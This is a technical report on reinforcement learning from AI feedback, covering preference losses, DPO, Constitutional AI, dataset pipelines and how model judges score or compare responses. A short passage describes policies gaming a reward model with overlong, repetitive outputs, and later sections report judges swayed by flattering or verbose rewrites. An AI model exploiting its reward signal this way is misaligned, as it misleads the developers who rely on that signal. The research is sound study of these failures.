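# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: scoring responses with a model judge, what it costs, and the alternatives

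## How preference labels train a model, and how AI came to supply them

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on preferences that another language model supplies. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. RLAIF keeps nearly all of the RLHF procedure but uses a model instead of people to mark the responses. The model being trained is called the policy. The model that marks the responses is the judge, usually a general-purpose language model prompted to rate or compare them.

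Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. Developers first train a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate good responses that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the reasons for adding preference training after SFT. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely a single correct response for a model to copy. People also find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write the ideal one.

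### From one prompt to a reward

The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences over the responses of 21 language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response reads, in full, "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the Ramaphosa response. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together form a preference pair. In PRISM the two responses came from different models, but in the usual pipeline the policy writes both by answering the same prompt twice with some randomness. The pair doesn't record why the person preferred one response or how strongly.

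A few thousand such pairs, or a few hundred thousand, can train a reward model. This is typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response. To connect rewards with choices, most of the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response at σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, over all pairs,

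loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Some invented rewards for the South African pair show how the loss behaves:

| r(Ramaphosa), chosen | r(Zuma), rejected | Gap | σ(gap) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss is high when the reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the preferred response's reward pulls ahead, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin change it little. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. If the rater had wrongly marked "Jacob Zuma" as better, the rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 would have produced a loss of 1.31, and training would have pushed them towards the wrong order.

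Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning can proceed without further labeling. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If this loop optimizes for reward alone, it goes wrong because the reward model has learned from the kind of responses the starting model writes, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks different. The policy can drift toward such text. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated outputs that earn high rewards but that people dislike. RLHF therefore deducts a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. For each response, the penalty is a coefficient β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the current policy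 and its probability under the starting model. At β = 0.1, a response that has become a hundred times likelier loses 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points of reward. The average of that log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so most papers call this the KL penalty. The penalty also preserves some variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

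### Training without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route. For any given reward function, the policy that best trades reward against the drift penalty has a known formula: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula also works backwards. Given a policy, the reward for which it would be optimal is β times the log ratio between its probability for the response and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so that awkward term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), with π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model:

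loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

At the first training step, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the Ramaphosa response e² (about 7) times more likely and the Zuma response e³ (about 20) times less likely, the log ratios become 2 and −3. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap between them is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

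DPO removes the reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the need to sample fresh responses from the policy during training. Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It is less settled whether DPO is the better choice for a given project. Liu and colleagues see a case for an explicit reward model when labels are scarce or the Bradley-Terry assumption fits poorly.

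DPO doesn't reduce the labelling work, though. It needs the same preference pairs, and a person or model still has to judge which response is better. In a very small experiment in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a policy of 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight candidate responses to each of 32 prompts. A judge compared 382 pairs of them, each pair twice, and gave consistent verdicts on 307. DPO used those verdicts directly, with no reward model. The first round used 89 training pairs and took four and a half minutes on a GPU. The trained model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4, but that is too few comparisons to say much about the method in general. Labelling was still necessary, since each of the 89 training pairs took two judge calls before DPO could use it.

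### Constitutional AI

In early RLHF, people supplied all the labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, used human-labelled comparisons to fine-tune GPT-3 and became the template for later work. Relying on human labels had two drawbacks. Tens of thousands of individual judgements do not give anyone a readable statement of the values behind them, and a developer who changes the objective has to collect the labels again.

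Both complaints appear in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced RLAIF. The paper also reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to sensitive questions, so the resulting assistant often refused to engage. Anthropic's remedy was to write a short list of principles (the "constitution") and have a model apply them, but only for harmlessness. People still supplied the helpfulness labels.

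They first tested whether a model could judge responses, using 438 pairs for which they had already settled which response was more helpful, honest or harmless. Large language models, answering in multiple-choice form, did nearly as well as preference models (their name for reward models) trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Reasoning step by step before answering helped the larger models considerably.

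The team gathered 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. In an earlier stage, an assistant trained only for helpfulness had drafted answers to these prompts, criticised them in light of the principles and rewritten them, and the team had fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. That fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model, now called a judge, read a few worked examples, followed in the same format by the conversation, one principle, the two responses labelled (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". There were 16 principles, and the code drew one at random for each comparison. One asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Others warn against choosing responses that are preachy or accusatory.

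Bai and colleagues used the probabilities that the judge assigned to (A) and (B), rescaled to sum to one, as the label, so the judge did not have to write anything. For example, a pair might be labeled 0.7 for (A) and 0.3 for (B). These soft labels worked much better than rounding each verdict to 1 or 0, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts it gave with 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

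When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, it put nearly all its probability on one answer, and policies trained on those labels drifted into extreme responses. To fix this, the team clamped every probability to between 40% and 60%. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why this could help. To match a label of 0.99, a reward model must give the two responses rewards that differ by 4.6, while a label of 0.6 requires a difference of only 0.4.

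The 182,831 AI comparisons, one per prompt, were combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI supplied about 57% of the labels. A single reward model was trained on the combined set, and reinforcement learning proceeded as in RLHF. People contributed more than the phrase "AI feedback" suggests. They wrote the principles (in an ad hoc way, according to the paper), the worked examples and many of the prompts, and the assistant that produced the first drafts for revision had learned helpfulness from human labels.

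Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. This result is weaker evidence for AI labels than it seems, because the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer a reasoned reply over an evasive one when both were harmless. The competing models' human labels predated that instruction and had probably rewarded evasion, which gave the AI-labelled models an advantage unrelated to who supplied the labels. Too much training also produced mannerisms, such as telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

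Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, pointed out that the earlier paper had never directly compared human and AI labels. They made that comparison using a judge model not fine-tuned for the task, and human evaluators liked the two resulting policies about equally on summarisation and helpful dialogue. Anthropic, where the practice began, has used descendants of the method on its Claude models since 2023. Claude now uses the company's constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

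### Two operations that share the name "scoring"

In this literature, "scoring" can mean two different requests to a judge. In single-response scoring, the judge rates one response on a fixed numerical scale. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues used pairwise comparison for all their labelling, though people often describe their method as having a model "score" responses.

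A single paper may have the judge both compare responses and rate them. To label pairs, Lee and colleagues have the judge choose between candidates "1" and "2", and they call the way they extract its preference a "scoring procedure". In their direct RLAIF variant, the judge rates a single response from 1 to 10, and that rating serves as the reward during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between. *From Weights to Words* (2026) likewise lists pairwise judgements and whole-number ratings from 0 to 5 as two "scoring variants". *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ratings of two responses against the same criteria yield a preference between them, but a preference cannot be turned back into ratings.

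Rating responses individually and comparing them in pairs can require the same number of judge calls. For 10,000 prompts with two responses each, rating every response takes 20,000 calls. Comparing every pair takes 10,000, or 20,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues arranged it to counter the judge's tendency to favour a position. Some pipelines do both. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), three judges rate each candidate from 1 to 5, and another judge call then compares the two candidates in every pair to confirm their order, so each pair that is kept has required at least seven judge calls.

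In this report, instance-wise labelling means any of these arrangements, in which the judge is called at least once for every example in the dataset. A reward model reduces the cost somewhat, because it replaces the judge once it has been trained. Bai and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on about 1.28 million prompts after collecting AI labels for 182,831. Direct RLAIF loses that saving, because the judge must rate each response that the policy writes during training. In either case, the cost rises in proportion to the number of examples the judge must see, and the developer has to pay much of it again when they rewrite the principles or want pairs from a newer policy.

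Instance-wise labelling also works on any pair of responses, regardless of their source or how close they are in quality, because the judge evaluates each pair separately. Methods that use the judge less give up some of that generality. They send it only part of the data, or they generate each pair so that the better response is known in advance. Papers on these methods, such as *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), compare their results with conventional RLAIF because the trade-off can only be assessed against a policy trained with a judge labelling every pair.

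## Turning a judge's scores into preference labels

Developers who have a judge label every pair generally collect prompts, sample responses, write the judge's instructions, obtain scores, form pairs, and then discard the pairs that training can't use. Published pipelines differ mostly in the middle steps. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, and open-model developers have widely reused the dataset. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, updated the procedure with newer models. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues had the judge compare two responses instead of rating them, and the label recorded how strongly the judge preferred one.

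### Prompts and responses

Cui and colleagues wanted ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so they chose six public datasets that test those qualities. Two of them, TruthfulQA and FalseQA, contain questions that invite a common misconception or rest on a false premise. They removed 48 prompts that shared a run of 13 words with the chat benchmarks they planned to use, and advised anyone testing on other benchmarks to repeat the check. The repeat check matters because TruthfulQA is itself a benchmark. *Tulu 3* tests on it and uses a copy of UltraFeedback with the TruthfulQA prompts removed.

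Under the more fine-grained Tulu check, a test question overlaps with a training prompt if more than half of the question's tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are in eight-token sequences that also appear in the prompt. If a training dataset overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any test, the team cleans or drops the dataset.

For each UltraFeedback prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote one response each. The pool ranged from Pythia-12B, a fairly weak open model, to GPT-4. UltraFeedback deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. If every response in one family's style were good, a reward model could learn to reward the style. When a family has both a 7-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter version, a similar style appears in both better and worse responses.

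*Tulu 3* draws responses from a pool of 22 outside models. For some prompts, the team also included a response from the policy itself, called on-policy data. Adding pairs that contain these responses gave the trained model a higher average score than using only other models' responses.

Lee and colleagues needed neither step. They took existing datasets of response pairs that people had already compared, such as 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and had a judge relabel the same pairs. This approach doesn't suit a developer with new prompts, but it is a good way to study judges because every AI label can be compared with a human one.

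### What one call to the judge covers

In each rating call, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 one prompt, all four responses, and a scoring guide for one of the four criteria. The guide for instruction-following, for instance, runs from 1 for an irrelevant response, through 3 for one that meets either the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, to 5 for full compliance. GPT-4 returned a rating and a short rationale for each response. Each prompt therefore took four calls and yielded sixteen ratings, and the whole dataset took about 256,000 calls for just over a million ratings. The team made roughly as many calls again, one per response, to collect written critiques with an overall score from 1 to 10. They used those critiques to train a separate model, not to produce the main preference labels.

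One of their examples is a question about the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following. It gave a 3 to a brief answer from Falcon-40B ("lacks detail"), a 4 to its own answer, and a 5 to each of two longer answers, one of them from a model with only 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 didn't favour its own answer here. It may have favoured longer answers, but we can't tell from one example.

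Cui and colleagues arranged the calls this way because splitting quality into criteria makes each question less ambiguous, and showing all four responses together should keep the judge from applying a different standard to each. The evidence that this arrangement helps is modest. They trained one reward model on the averaged criterion ratings and another on the overall scores from the critiques, adding the same human-preference datasets to both. The first predicted human preferences 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%, and most of the difference came from a single dataset. The critique calls also showed GPT-4 one response at a time, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using separate criteria from the effect of showing the responses side by side.

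*Tulu 3* keeps the four criteria and the scale from 1 to 5, and uses GPT-4o as the judge. Each criterion has its own prompt template. With four responses per prompt, scoring takes four calls if each call covers all the responses, as in UltraFeedback, and sixteen if each covers only one. Anyone copying the recipe should settle which to use first.

### Forming pairs and throwing some away

The sixteen ratings for each prompt must be converted into at least one preference pair. Both pipelines average each response's ratings on the four criteria, so a response rated 5, 4, 5 and 4 gets 4.5. An average of four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values, so ties are common, and a tied pair has no chosen response.

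Suppose the four responses to a prompt have average scores of 4.5, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.75. One option is to use every pair that isn't tied, which here gives five pairs. Cui and colleagues come close to this. They trained their reward model on 340,025 UltraFeedback pairs, or about 5.3 per prompt. Using all six pairs per prompt would have given 383,802. Ties probably explain most of the difference, though Cui and colleagues give no reason for it.

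The company Argilla introduced the rule of pairing the best response with a worse one when it repackaged UltraFeedback as chosen and rejected responses, though people often attribute the rule to the original dataset. *Tulu 3* similarly takes the response with the highest average as chosen and picks the rejected one at random from those with a lower average. In the example, the 4.5 response would be paired with one of the 4.0 responses two times out of three, and with the 2.75 response otherwise.

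A third rule keeps only the best and worst responses to each prompt. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, sampled five responses per prompt from the policy and had a judge compare all ten pairs to find the best and worst. For 60,000 prompts, this took 600,000 comparisons and produced at most 60,000 preference pairs. Pairing the best with the worst gives the widest quality gap and presumably the fewest wrong labels, because a judge is more likely to make mistakes when two responses are close in quality. However, the policy then gets no closely matched pairs to learn from.

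*Tulu 3* tested whether taking more pairs from each prompt improves DPO training. The team built datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from the same UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and trained a model on each. The model trained on the largest dataset did about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly as pairs were added. Adding new prompts did help. A developer training with DPO should therefore add new prompts before taking more pairs from existing ratings.

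Averages also carry information about the size of the gap, which a plain preference pair throws away. Cui and colleagues kept some of it by putting a margin, m, into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

The margin is the difference between the two average ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the South African pair, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.47 with a margin of 0.5. The higher loss makes training push the two rewards further apart when the judge's ratings differ widely.

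Ties are the obvious pairs to discard. It is harder to decide what to do when the chosen response is only the best of several bad ones. For one part of its data, *Tulu 3* added automatically checkable constraints to the prompts, then checked about 66,000 chosen responses against them. Only about 26,000 passed, so in about 60% of these pairs, the response that GPT-4o had rated highest broke at least one explicit instruction. GPT-4o may still have ranked the responses correctly, because all four may have failed.

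Even so, removing the failures helped very little. The filtered pairs raised the score on a test of such constraints by one point and slightly lowered the overall average, and the team used the unfiltered set in its final mixture. That mixture has 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The judge-and-average procedure produced most of them.

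### Soft labels from token probabilities

A judge's whole-number ratings are coarse, and so is a bare verdict that response 1 is better. Constitutional AI used the judge's probabilities as labels instead, and Lee and colleagues later worked out the method in more detail. Their prompt contains instructions, worked examples in some versions, the text and the two candidate summaries, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". The next token should be "1" or "2". They take the log-probability that the judge assigns to each and rescale the two probabilities to sum to one. They then repeat this with the summaries swapped and average the results.

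In an invented example, summary A comes first in the first call, and the judge gives log-probabilities of −0.4 to "1" and −1.8 to "2". These are probabilities of 0.67 and 0.17, and the remaining 0.16 belongs to tokens that the code ignores. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A a share of 0.80. In the second call, A comes second, and the judge gives log-probabilities of −0.9 to "1" and −0.7 to "2", so A's share is 0.55. Averaging the two shares gives a soft label of 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B. If a judge always gave 0.9 to the summary that came first, the averaged label would be 0.5 for each summary, so it would show no preference between them.

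The reward model trains on this label, p, with a loss that weighs both possible outcomes:

loss = −p log σ( r(A) − r(B) ) − (1 − p) log σ( r(B) − r(A) )

When p = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When p = 0.68, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by about 0.75, and it rises if the gap widens. DPO in its usual form needs one chosen and one rejected response, so the developer has to round the label, and labels of 0.68 and 0.98 become identical.

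Lee and colleagues also had the judge reason before answering. The judge first writes a rationale, then the code appends it to the original prompt, adds the ending, and reads the two probabilities as before. Both versions require access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. With those services, the developer has to parse a written verdict instead.

### Using the score itself as the reward

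Direct RLAIF applies the same idea to scoring single responses and uses the judge's score as the reward. This avoids what Lee and colleagues call a stale reward model, one trained on responses that no longer resemble the policy's. The prompt for summaries describes the judge as an expert rater, sets a scoring scale from 1 for "awful" to 10 for a perfect summary, and ends with "SCORE:".

The code then reads the probability of each of the ten possible scores, rescales them to sum to one, and takes the average score that they imply. With x for the prompt, y for the response and P(i | y, x) for the probability of score i, the formula is

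s(y | x) = 1 × P(1 | y, x) + 2 × P(2 | y, x) + … + 10 × P(10 | y, x)

Suppose the judge gives one response probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for scores of 6, 7 and 8. Its expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Another response gets 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for an expected score of 7.2. The most likely score for both is 7, so they would tie if the judge reported only that score.

The last step rescales the result to run from −1 to 1, most simply by subtracting 5.5 and dividing by 4.5, which turns 7.1 into 0.356 and 7.2 into 0.378. Whether such a small difference is meaningful depends on how well the judge's probabilities track quality. But a policy in training often writes responses of similar quality, and whole-number scores would give many of them the same reward.

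Some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0", so on a 1-to-10 scale the probability of the token "1" mixes the worst score with the best. A scale that stops at 9 or 5 avoids the problem. The expected score is also useful outside reinforcement learning. A developer who rates responses to build preference pairs can get a label by comparing 7.2 with 7.1, where whole-number scores would have tied.

Lee and colleagues used their smallest judge for direct RLAIF to save computation, and human evaluators still liked the resulting policies at least as well as those from the usual method.

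### What the instructions do to human agreement

To compare ways of prompting, Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a verdict and counted how often it matched the human one. They did this on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks, with the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's main model family in 2023. A selection of the results, as percentages:

| Judge's instructions | Summarization | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
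|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short, two worked examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Short, reasoning first | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, eight worked examples | 69.8 | – | – |

The short instructions contain little more than the question of which summary is better. The detailed ones define coherence, accuracy and coverage, as a guide for human raters would. On summarization, detailed instructions and reasoning together raised the judge's agreement with humans from 76.1% to 78.0%. Either one alone produced most of that gain.

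These gains carried over only partly to dialogue. For helpfulness, reasoning added 1.3 points under the short instructions and almost nothing under the detailed ones. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and using eight of them made summarization results considerably worse. Lee and colleagues suspected they had chosen a poor example, so they tried ten different ones with the short instructions. The best only matched the result with no example.

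With about 3,500 pairs, chance can move each figure by up to 1.4 points either way. Comparisons between prompts are a bit more precise because every prompt was tested on the same pairs, but most of the differences in the table are still small enough that they may be due to chance. The summarization figures are high partly because that task used only pairs on which the human rater had been very confident.

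Averaging over several rationales lowered the judge's agreement with humans. The idea is common for arithmetic problems, where a model samples many chains of reasoning and the most frequent answer is used. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 rationales per call and averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a sampling temperature of 0.3 (temperature sets how random the output is) and to 72.8% at 1.0. Four samples gave nearly the same results as sixteen.

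Averaging sampled rationales didn't beat using a single rationale, which took a sixteenth of the work, probably because of the temperature. The single rationale came from a judge that always picked its most likely next token, and sampling produces sloppier text. In one sampled rationale, the judge credited the second summary with mentioning that some adopted kittens had Giardia, when only the first summary did. Averaging may well beat a single rationale sampled at the same temperature.

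The size of the judge mattered far more than its instructions. On summarization, the smallest PaLM 2 matched human preferences 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8%, and the largest 78.0%. The gain from a better judge shrinks as judges improve, and it may be close to zero among strong ones. *Tulu 3* compared five judges, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, by training a model on each judge's labels for the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

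Figures for human agreement are hard to compare between papers. Cui and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with an individual rater 59.7% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with 78.0%, because their raters could also declare a tie, so random guessing would have scored 33% instead of 50%. The raters also agreed with one another slightly less often than GPT-4 agreed with them.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

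The PaLM 2 figures are now out of date, so they are useful for the direction of an effect but hardly at all for its size. Shi and colleagues tested eleven open judges from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on five datasets of human comparisons. They gave each judge every pair in both orders.

Average agreement with humans was 72.3% with a plain prompt and 71.2% when the models were asked to reason first, so these results don't show the small benefit that Lee and colleagues found. The margins of error overlap, and none of the eleven models is of the later kind that reasons at length by default, so it is worth testing whether reasoning first helps the particular judge being used.

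A reference answer helped much more. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each prompt and showed its answer to the judge along with the two responses. Their prompt tells the judge to treat the reference as a successful response, to check facts against it, and to mark down material that goes beyond it. Average agreement rose to 79.1%. Part of that came from better instructions, because the team's own prompt without a reference already reached 73.7%, which leaves 5.4 points for the reference itself. (Their judge-by-judge figures average out at 75.8% and 80.0%, which would put the gain nearer four points.)

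The results depend on how the prompt uses the reference. An earlier prompt that included the same GPT-4o answers but gave little guidance on using them scored 74.0%, while a prompt that simply asked which response is more similar to the reference scored 77.7%. The method also improved single-response scoring.

Weak judges gained the most from a reference. Compared with the team's own prompt without one, Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3-8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and one mid-sized judge got slightly worse. This suggests that a reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks. With a reference, any two judges also agreed on more pairs, 81.4% on average, up from 76.6%.

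A developer with access to GPT-4o could have it judge the pairs directly, but references can be reused. A strong model answers each prompt once, and a cheap judge can then compare any number of responses to that answer, including responses from later versions of the policy. Shi and colleagues paid about 40 dollars for DeepSeek-V3 to write references for 60,000 prompts, and a small judge used them in 600,000 comparisons. A judge as strong as the model that wrote the references has little to gain from them, but references edited by people improved even frontier judges in a small test on pairs built to mislead.

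## Scoring one response at a time or comparing two

When a model judge scores two responses separately, the scores often tie, which leaves the developer without a preference label. When it compares them directly, it almost always picks one, even if they are equally good, and their tone or order can decide which. The developer can drop tied pairs but won't notice the wrong labels that go into the training data.

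### Single scores tie

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a system samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Picking the preferred response for a preference pair is much the same decision. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four responses of broadly similar quality, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 rated each response separately on a scale of 0 to 100.

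GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. The reference scores that Landesberg used to check the ratings tied on only 16.1% of pairs, so most of the pairs that GPT-5 tied had different reference scores.

Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly to find out whether it could tell such responses apart. The prompt allowed a tie only if the responses were "truly indistinguishable".

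| On the same 7,000 pairs | Single scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right, where the judge decided | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Single scores tied on 3,662 pairs in which one response was better by the reference measure. Direct comparison picked a response in 97.9% of these pairs and was right on 78.5%. A developer would have got about 2,800 labels from the ratings and 6,700 from the comparisons, and a larger share of the comparison labels would have been right. The results in both columns are slightly inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary response against a deliberately unhelpful one.

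Here, "right" means agreeing with the reference scores, which were between 0 and 1 and came with each response in an earlier data release. Landesberg took them as given. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five sets of responses, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Its reference scores came from the same version of GPT-5 that later acted as the judge. If the data are the same, the 78.5% measures how well GPT-5's comparisons match scores that GPT-5 had already given, and it isn't evidence about human preferences. GPT-5's own tie rates don't depend on the reference, so they aren't affected.

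Some other judges also tie often. On 500 of the prompts, four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, tied on 55% to 61% of pairs, while GPT-5.2 tied on 24.8%. A judge that ties often can still be accurate on the rest. Counting only the pairs each judge didn't tie, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the reference on 77.7% and GPT-5.2 on 76.5%.

Some judges also bunch their scores at the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges rated solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, but two Qwen3 models put most of their scores near 10, so their scores did little to distinguish the solutions.

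### Using the whole distribution over scores

A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties. GPT-5 used only a fifth of its scale. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave GPT-4o a scale of 99 points instead of 9, and its tie rate rose from 17% to 20%. Llama-3.1-8B's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%.

The expected score, which weights each possible score by the judge's probability for it, works better. Wang and colleagues tested it with four judges on two sets of response pairs with human labels, RewardBench and MT-Bench. Across 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set, using the average of the distribution beat using the most likely answer in 92. These are the accuracies for single-response scoring without reasoning, with a tie counted as half right:

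| Judge and test | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Most of the gain comes from ties. On the RewardBench pairs where GPT-4o's most likely scores tied, its expected scores picked the better response 72% of the time. For Llama the figure was 69%. These labels are less reliable than those for untied pairs, but much better than chance. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that scoring from the distribution usually works better than taking the most likely score, and that no one score range works best for every judge and dataset.

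Asking the judge to reason before scoring can undo this benefit, because a judge that has written out an argument tends to put nearly all its probability on one score, as the Constitutional AI judge did with its verdicts. On RewardBench, reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution by more than half and lowered Llama's accuracy with expected scores from 79.3% to 72.7%. A developer who plans to use expected scores should therefore try a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning.

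If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, averaging several scores for the same response is a weak substitute. Landesberg averaged five scores per response in a pilot on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy in picking the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Token probabilities can also be poorly calibrated when used as soft labels for comparisons. Landesberg checked them on 490 pairs. In the group where the judge gave response A an average probability of 98%, A was better only 61% of the time by the reference measure. Asking the judge to write down the probability that A was better cut the average error from 0.27 to 0.12. The Constitutional AI judge was fairly well calibrated, so calibration varies between judges and is worth checking for each new one before training on its soft labels.

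### Comparisons are easier to mislead

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a losing response could win if it were made more attractive but no better. They chose three features that shouldn't affect the verdict: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (more words, and more complicated ones) and sycophancy (flattery and eager agreement). They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, recorded which one the judge preferred, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the other to add one of the features. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

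The judges switched their preference to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses, and in about 9% when they scored each one separately. The three features had almost equal effects. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, and the larger ones weren't reliably harder to mislead. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters switched in 37.8% of comparisons, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in 32.8%. Position bias doesn't explain the result, because the team ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results.

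Because MT-Bench questions are open-ended, nobody can verify that o3-mini left the quality of a response unchanged, so some of the flips may have been justified. Scores that rarely separate two responses are also hard to flip, so some of the apparent robustness may come from failing to detect differences between responses.

A second test deals with the first problem. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with formatting rules that code can check, such as a request to explain how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs that include the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion". Both responses in a pair followed all the rules, but one had an added feature. The researchers told the judge to consider only the formatting and let it answer with a tie, so every pair should have tied. The pairs did tie 85% to 93% of the time when the judge scored each response separately, but only 2% to 7% of the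 time when it compared the two.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that comparing responses strengthens a judge's bias toward long answers and an authoritative tone. The paper proposes PREPAIR, in which the judge reasons about each response separately before comparing them. PREPAIR improved accuracy on LLMBar, a test built around misleading responses, and beat single-response scoring on MT-Bench. It is worth trying when comparisons seem to reward style.

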